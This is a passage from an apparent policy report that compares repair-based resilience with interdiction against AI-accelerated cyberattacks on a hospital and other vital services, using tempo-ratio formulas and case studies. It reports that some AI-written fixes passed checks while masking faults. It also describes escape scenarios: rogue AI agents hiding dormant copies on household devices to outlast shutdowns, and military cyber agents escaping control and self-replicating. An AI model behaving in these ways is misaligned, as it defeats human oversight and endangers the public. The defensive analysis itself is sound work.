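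Rebuilding often enough can make an attack unprofitable. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as two days of control are worth. If the hospital rebuilds more often than every four days, an attacker who doesn't know the schedule gets less than two days of control per break-in on average, and loses money. AI weakens this deterrent by making break-ins cheaper. If the cost falls to the value of one hour of control, the hospital has to rebuild more often than every two hours. Frequent rebuilding also won't deter an attacker who wants to cause harm whatever the cost.

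### How fast AI can write a fix

A server rebuilt with its old flaw is still open to the next break-in, so the pace of fixing flaws matters too. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) gives the results of a contest run by the US defence research agency, in which seven AI systems had to find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real software. Together, the systems found 54 of them (86%) and fixed 43 (68%). They submitted fixes in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and fixed 25%.

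The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25 of these, 12 of which the systems fixed.

Many fixes that passed every automatic check were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI agents fix the planted flaws, and human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 passing fixes from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%). Some rejected fixes stopped a program from crashing without removing the cause, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could run. Others changed what the program did in ways that its tests didn't cover.

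Both agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But people will still have to review the fixes as long as they can't tell in advance which ones are wrong. Reviewing these 110 fixes took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per fix, which is roughly as long as the contest systems needed to produce one.

Reliability was also a problem. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the six-day final. A hospital that relies on automatic repair would need a plan for when the repair system fails.

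### Why most fixes arrive late

According to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in October 2026, after a September batch of nearly 1,000 that was already about ten times the usual size. The year's total had passed 4,000 by then. The previous record was 1,261, in 2020. Microsoft credits AI language models with finding so many flaws. The fixes add to the work of companies' security teams, who often have to test each update before installing it in case it breaks other software.

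Checking 1,400 fixes for mistakes would take only about 25 person-weeks at the contest reviewers' pace, but the work falls to the people who know each program. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers with other jobs, and a reviewer who has finished one project can't easily take over another project's backlog.

The stages of a fix run at different speeds because they depend on different things:

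- **Finding** a flaw is easy to speed up, because thousands of agents can search at once and a crash is quick to confirm.
- **Writing** a fix is also fast, but a program that no longer crashes may still be wrong.
- **Testing** requires knowing what the software is supposed to do, including things that nobody wrote down.
- **Installing** has to wait until the hospital can spare the machine, and for some equipment until the manufacturer approves the change.

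Suppose a fix takes 10 days to write, 20 to test and 30 to install. If AI cuts the writing to 45 minutes, the total falls from 60 days to about 50. If AI also cuts the testing to 5 days, the total falls to about 35. Installation still takes 30 of those days, whereas the PaperCut attacker struck four days after the fixes came out.

AI will probably take over more of the testing. People will likely keep the decision to install for longer, because someone has to answer for a scanner that stops working after an update. The October 2025 essay in Schneier on Security describes possible future networks that find and fix their own flaws without waiting for the software's maker. It also raises the questions of who would be liable if such a fix were wrong and whether it would still work with the maker's later updates.

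Installing the most urgent fixes first can make up for some of the delay. Krebs quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who points out that the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited flaws so far in 2026. A hospital could install those 26 fixes within days and take longer over the rest. But the government adds a flaw to the list only after attackers have used it on somebody.

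On this evidence, AI speeds up attacks more than repairs wherever people have to test and install each fix. The gap is smaller for phones and web browsers, which usually install updates automatically. Most of these figures measure the share of attempts that do damage, not the recovery time. Faster fixes shorten recovery only when staff must patch the vulnerability before reconnecting.

### Replacing weak cryptography

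Sometimes a repair takes years even when the fix existed before anyone found the flaw. This happened with SHA-1, a method that gives each file a short fingerprint for detecting changes. In 2005 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed that it was weaker than its designers had intended. Its stronger successor, SHA-2, was already a US standard, yet the main web browsers kept accepting website certificates based on SHA-1 until 2017. The US standards agency NIST wants SHA-1 out of use by the end of 2030.

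AI may find the next such weakness much sooner, and it can help companies search their code for the old method. But much of the remaining work depends on others, because both ends of a connection have to support the same method. A company can't turn off the old one until its customers and suppliers are ready. Some older devices can't run the new methods, so their owners have to replace them.

A hospital would probably need longer than a software company. It may have scanners, door locks and drug pumps from dozens of manufacturers, and it can't rewrite their software itself. Until the last manufacturer provides an update, the old cryptography has to stay in use somewhere on the hospital's network.

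The tempo ratio doesn't apply to a weakness that nobody has yet used in an attack. As with the voter register, the useful comparison is between the repair time and the time left, in this case until an attacker can exploit the weakness. For SHA-1 that time was long, since researchers first produced two different files with the same fingerprint in 2017, twelve years after the warning. AI could make it much shorter for the next weakness. If a weakness affects encryption, anyone who has already recorded a hospital's traffic may be able to read it later, and the switch will protect only what the hospital sends afterwards.

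## Deciding whether interdiction is the remaining option

If the hospital has sped up its rebuild, enlarged its buffers and hardened its logins, and its tempo ratio is still too high, somebody has to stop some of the attacks before they arrive. The share of attacks that must be stopped depends on the remaining ratio, r, and the highest ratio the hospital can tolerate, m.

If interdiction stops a share p of the attacks that would otherwise do damage, the ratio falls to r(1 − p). For that to be no higher than m,

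p ≥ 1 − m ÷ r.

The table uses m = 0.5, which under the queue rule means full service half the time. The last column gives the number of test attacks a defence must stop without a miss before an analyst can be 95% confident that it meets the required share.

| Ratio without interdiction | Share to stop | Attacks that may get through | Ratio if the share is one point lower | Test attacks stopped in a row |
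|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1 in 4 | 0.52 | 11 |
| 20 | 97.5% | 1 in 40 | 0.70 | 119 |
| 200 | 99.75% | 1 in 400 | 2.5 | About 1,200 |

Interdiction may also fail when attacks come too fast for repair, because it then has almost no room for misses. At a ratio of 200, if the share of attacks stopped falls by one percentage point, five times as many get through. The failure of resilience is therefore not enough to show that interdiction can take over.

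### Catching attacks or removing their source

A spam filter or firewall has to stop each attack separately, while arresting an attacker once stops everything that attacker would have sent. Removing attackers can therefore more plausibly stop a very high share of attacks than filtering can. If one group is behind all the attacks and the police shut it down for good, they stop 100% of the attacks, whatever the ratio was.

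But most targets have more than one attacker. If ten equally active groups together produce a ratio of 20, removing nine still leaves a ratio of 2, four times what the hospital can tolerate.

Temporary removal also bunches the attacks. Suppose the police shut down the hospital's only attacker for three months at a time, and between shutdowns the attacker strikes every five days for a month. Over the four months, the ratio averages 0.5, but the six attacks all come within thirty days and create sixty days of work for one crew. The hospital is fully working half the time, as it would be with random attacks at the same average rate, but each outage lasts sixty days instead of an average of twenty, so a buffer that covers the usual outage would run out.

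### How quickly attackers come back

Attackers also have to rebuild after an attack on their own systems, so interdiction has its own tempo test, which compares the attacker's rebuilding time with the interval between disruptions. Three operations against criminal groups show how much rebuilding time can vary.

Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals, including ransomware groups. Police forces from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 and later used them to delete the malware from victims' machines. LockBit supplied ransomware to partners who carried out the attacks. In February 2024 police seized its servers and websites and identified many of its partners. In May 2025 Microsoft and several governments seized or blocked about 2,300 web addresses used by Lumma Stealer, password-stealing malware that criminals rent.

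| Operation | Time until the first return | Effect after the return |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | About nine and a half months | About 130,000 infected computers by March 2022, against 1.6 million before |
| LockBit, February 2024 | Five days | Monthly attacks in the UK down 73% by May 2024; new version of the ransomware in September 2025 |
| Lumma Stealer, May 2025 | Weeks | Number of targeted accounts back to its usual level by July 2025 |

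The Emotet counts come from the network company Lumen and the US Justice Department, the LockBit figure from Britain's National Crime Agency, and the Lumma finding from the security company Trend Micro.

The differences probably depend on how hard it was to replace what each group lost. Lumma recovered quickly because the web addresses it lost were cheap to replace. Emotet's operators lost the infected computers and needed another criminal network to start again. LockBit had new servers within a week, but its partners knew the police had seen their records. The National Crime Agency said the number of active partners fell from 194 to 69.

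As with the fuel plant at Leuna, the rebuilding time depends on the level of recovery the analyst chooses. LockBit's website was back in five days, but its attacks in the UK were still far below their earlier level after more than two months.

A 73% cut in LockBit's attacks would bring a ratio of up to about 1.85 down to 0.5 or less if LockBit were the only attacker. If it accounted for a quarter of the attacks on a hospital, total attacks would fall by only 18%. Some of its partners would probably also join other groups. Chainalysis reports that ransomware victims paid about 35% less in 2024 than in 2023, but that the groups' websites listed more victims than in any earlier year. Measuring interdiction by the money criminals lost would therefore miss that hospitals and firms might be facing just as many outages.

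#### How often defenders must strike again

Suppose an attacker needs B days to rebuild after each disruption and then attacks at the usual rate until the next one, t days later. The disruptions stop a share B ÷ (B + t) of the attacks. Setting that equal to 1 − m ÷ r gives the longest time the defenders can take to find and disrupt the attacker again:

t = B × m ÷ (r − m).

| Ratio without interdiction | Longest time to strike again if rebuilding takes 291 days, as with Emotet | If it takes 5 days, as with LockBit's website |
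|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 days | 40 hours |
| 20 | About 7 days | 3 hours |
| 200 | About 17 hours | 18 minutes |

Police operations take far longer than this to prepare. German investigators had been working on Emotet since August 2018, 29 months before the takedown. European prosecutors opened a joint case on LockBit 22 months before its takedown. Repeat operations can be quicker. Operation Endgame, a series of international takedowns, took place in May 2024, May 2025 and November 2025. One of its targets, the malware Bumblebee, returned about five months after the first operation and was targeted again in the second. If that pattern continued, Bumblebee would be out of action for about five months in twelve, or about 40% of the time, well short of the 75% needed even at a ratio of 2.

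Attackers can quickly replace the accounts and rented servers behind their AI agents, and those who run an openly downloadable model on their own computers have no account for a provider to close. Interdiction would have a lasting effect only if it removed something slower to replace, such as the people behind the attacks, a stock of unpublished software flaws or a large supply of AI chips.

### Options against rogue AI agents

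If the attacker is an AI system outside anyone's control, there may be nobody to arrest. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND research institute, 2025) examines three last resorts for a system that has spread around the world and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. Vermeer chose options that the United States could in principle carry out alone, quickly and with global reach.

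| Option | Why it might fail | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Buildings shield equipment, and nobody can know the real effect without trying it | Severe damage to power grids; other nuclear states could take it for a first strike |
| A shutdown of the global internet | The network has too many alternative routes, and a capable AI might not need the systems that people rely on to find addresses | Loss of essential services, and of the means to coordinate the response |
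| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down and delete it | Limits that keep the tool under control may also make it too weak | The tool itself could get out of control |

Vermeer finds none of these options reliable and considers the AI tools the most promising, though highly speculative. A hunting tool would have one clear advantage in computing power, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue system would have to steal what it used. An internet shutdown would only contain the rogue system, so people would still have to remove it by other means. Vermeer concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis and that preventing one matters most.

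These conclusions don't cover local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, which Vermeer leaves out but says are probably critical to any overall strategy. Gruetzemacher ranks interdiction measures in classes, starting with local ones that affect at most a single facility. The next class restricts computing, networks and robots more widely, and the highest shuts down power and production. For accidental failures, automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges could carry out some of these measures.

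A shutdown also damages the functions it is meant to protect. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests ordering a class of containment only when the incident's harm is roughly as large as the containment's. Suppose a network shutdown closes the hospital for ten days but stops an attacker who would have kept it closed for sixty. The hospital gains fifty days of operation. But if dormant copies of the attacking system restart when the network returns, the ten-day closure has brought no benefit. Gruetzemacher describes how a rogue system might hide such copies on household devices and have them wait for news that the restrictions were ending.

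Acting against the wrong system would be just as wasteful. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need. If officials blamed a foreign government for an attack that no government controlled, retaliation could start a war and leave the attacks as frequent as before.

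### The case for resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the knowledge is widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and malicious actors ignore licences. The attempt could also make society more fragile. If many services depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all. And if a restricted model leaks, defenders who had relied on the restriction will be unprepared.

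*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) estimates that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restriction can delay access by only that long. Controls on nuclear weapons at least had enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, and they still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Software makers responded to the early internet worms by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically and paying people to report flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nobody stopped the worms by restricting access to computers.

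They also concede that the worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Organisations are slow to adopt new technology, but attackers don't have to go through the same process, so slow adoption offers no protection against them. They also accept that resilience depends on many agencies and firms acting, and that the US government has so far done little to organise them.

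A ratio above one doesn't refute this position, because Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" broadly to include making harm less likely after dangerous capabilities have spread. That covers much of what counts as hardening here. They reject restricting access to AI, but make an exception for the long run. They concede that some of their own proposals, such as open models and competing regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course.

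Another argument for resilience is based on accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, considers failures inevitable once companies put AI agents into systems already complex and tightly connected. A country's success would then depend on how much of AI's benefit remains after subtracting the cost of the damage. In one of Jackson's illustrations, a country that adopts advanced AI later than its rival but has 5% lower incident costs eventually overtakes it.

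In the worst of Jackson's four scenarios, which stops short of global catastrophe, incidents caused by others repeatedly hit companies and countries. Resilience is most valuable there because those without it might not survive. But it can still fall short if incidents arrive faster than anyone can repair the damage.

Jackson also combines repair with what this report calls interdiction. Companies would keep ways to work without AI, but they would also limit how fast agents can act, block traffic from agents that misbehave and install switches to stop them. Data centres would be able to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the rest. The speed limit is especially useful because it caps the number of attacks in a given time, however capable the agent becomes.

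### The case for restricting dangerous systems first

Some damage can't wait for repair, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue about engineered pathogens in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They propose controls modelled on those for weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, companies would protect their most powerful models from theft, and the models would refuse requests that could help cause mass harm. They also expect states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence with threats to sabotage rival projects.

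Chips and stolen models are better targets than web addresses because an attacker can't easily replace them. Restriction may also prevent the first attack, whereas takedowns usually come after many. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, guarding the best models won't reduce the number of attacks much if an attacker can do enough damage with an openly available one.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry about software agents that an army builds to attack infrastructure and then loses control of. Unlike a rogue armed drone, such an agent would not run out of fuel or ammunition, and it could spread copies or pieces of itself over many networks and replace the ones defenders delete. Defenders might never be sure they had found the last piece. Complete removal could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's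 telecommunications.

If that is right, stopping such an agent before it escapes is far easier than stopping it afterwards. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model split across distant machines would run slowly, which might limit how often it could attack, but they think well-funded states could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

Dubber and Lazar first recommend preventing such agents from spreading. They say states shouldn't pass them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before releasing similar tools. But they doubt a treaty would be enough, because inspectors can't easily verify compliance and stolen code spreads quickly. They also fear a ban would make defenders complacent. They therefore ask for tools to detect and disable escaped agents, for networks divided into separate sections, and for manual controls and records that don't depend on computers.

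### The case for doing both

The formula for the required share is a good argument for combining interdiction with resilience. Suppose the ratio is 20 and the hospital can tolerate 0.5. Interdiction alone would have to stop 97.5% of attacks. If the hospital could rebuild four times as fast, the ratio would fall to 5 and the required share to 90%. If hardening then halved the number of attacks that do damage, the required share would fall to 80%, so one attack in five could get through instead of one in forty.

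Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order a network or power shutdown in time if they know that people will still have food, medicine and a working government. A rogue AI that can weigh its chances may also be less likely to attempt a takeover if the threat of a shutdown is credible. But preparing for a shutdown could make leaders too willing to order one on weak evidence, so good attribution is still needed.

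The two approaches conflict in places. Giving hospitals and small software projects the best flaw-finding models helps them repair their systems faster, but keeping those models away from attackers makes this harder to do. Tracking chips, arresting criminals and stockpiling transformers conflict only over money and attention.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about how often attackers can do damage. If attacks are rare, repair is enough and restriction does more harm than it prevents. Neither repair nor ordinary policing will be enough if attacks are very frequent. The estimates for schools differed by a factor of more than a thousand, so each side can find support in them. There is no public record yet of an AI-run campaign repeatedly disabling a vital service, which favours resilience for now.

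People also disagree about whether AI will speed up repair as much as attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders have long had tools that find flaws far faster than people can, and have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. That is a good reason to expect faster software fixes, but not faster approval of updates for hospital scanners or faster delivery of electrical transformers.

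The remaining dispute is about the drawbacks and errors of interdiction. Suppose an AI company handles 100 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are part of an attack. A filter that catches 99.75% of those and wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the rest would miss two or three attack requests but refuse about 100,000 legitimate ones. Only about 1% of the blocked requests would be part of an attack. Many of the others might come from defenders looking for flaws in their own systems, so the filter could slow down repair.

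Kapoor and Narayanan would demand stronger reasons for a measure that acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did nothing wrong or bypasses the normal process of government. By that standard, a ban on open models needs far more justification than seizing LockBit's servers, which needs little. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would presumably answer that for an engineered pandemic, proof of harm would come too late.

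### Whether there is a critical ratio

The ratio at which resilience fails depends on the kind of harm. For the three simple repair rules, an analyst can calculate the highest tolerable ratio from s, the share of time that the function must be fully working.

| Share of time in full function | No added work: (1 − s) ÷ s | Restart: −ln s | Queue: 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
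| 90% | 0.11 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A limit of one is therefore too lenient for most vital services. The limit can be higher when people need only a minimum level of service, or when stocks and substitutes make up the shortfall, as they did for German ball bearings.

No limit of this kind works for permanent harm, damage that spreads by itself, systems whose repair depends on what still works, or functions with a fixed deadline.

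### A decision procedure

1. Name the function and list the ways an attack could harm people. Set aside any harm that repair cannot undo, because it needs prevention whatever the ratio.
2. Set the floor and the share of the time that service must stay above it. Do this before timing any repairs.
3. Measure the mean recovery time to that level from the start of the attack. Include the time to refill buffers and the wait for shared crews and parts.
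4. Estimate how often attackers damage this same function. Give a low, a middle and a high figure, and the largest number of targets they could hit at once.
5. Find out what a second attack does to a half-finished repair, and choose the calculation to match. If damage spreads, or repair depends on what still works, don't rely on the tempo ratio.
6. Calculate r for each estimate and compare it with m. If r is below m even for the high estimate, and the buffers would outlast the largest simultaneous attack, resilience is enough for now.
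7. If r is too high, recalculate it with the spares, fallbacks, smaller units and hardening that could realistically be in place before the attacks are expected.
8. If it is still too high, work out 1 − m ÷ r. Identify the attackers behind that share, what they would find slowest to replace, and how soon defenders could strike again after they return.
9. Estimate the damage that interdiction would do, including the cost of acting against the wrong target. Compare it with the harm from the attacks it would prevent.
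10. If interdiction can't reach the required share at a bearable cost, look for ways to depend less on the function. A town might keep local wells, for example.

### Signs that someone has misapplied the test

- The attack interval comes from break-ins per second or from a whole sector, while the recovery time is for one victim.
- The analyst compares the attackers expected in 2028 with the repair crews of 2026.
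- The recovery time comes from a drill or a quiet year, with no adversary working against the repair.
- The floor moved after the analyst had seen the result.
- "Resilience" means only repair in the argument that it fails, but includes hardening and planning in the conclusion that governments should give up on it.
- The analyst gives one ratio, although the low and high estimates would lead to opposite decisions.
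- The analyst treats a low ratio as reassurance about deaths, leaked secrets or other permanent harm.
- The case for interdiction ends with the failure of repair, and gives no required share, no rebuilding time for the attacker and no estimate of side effects.
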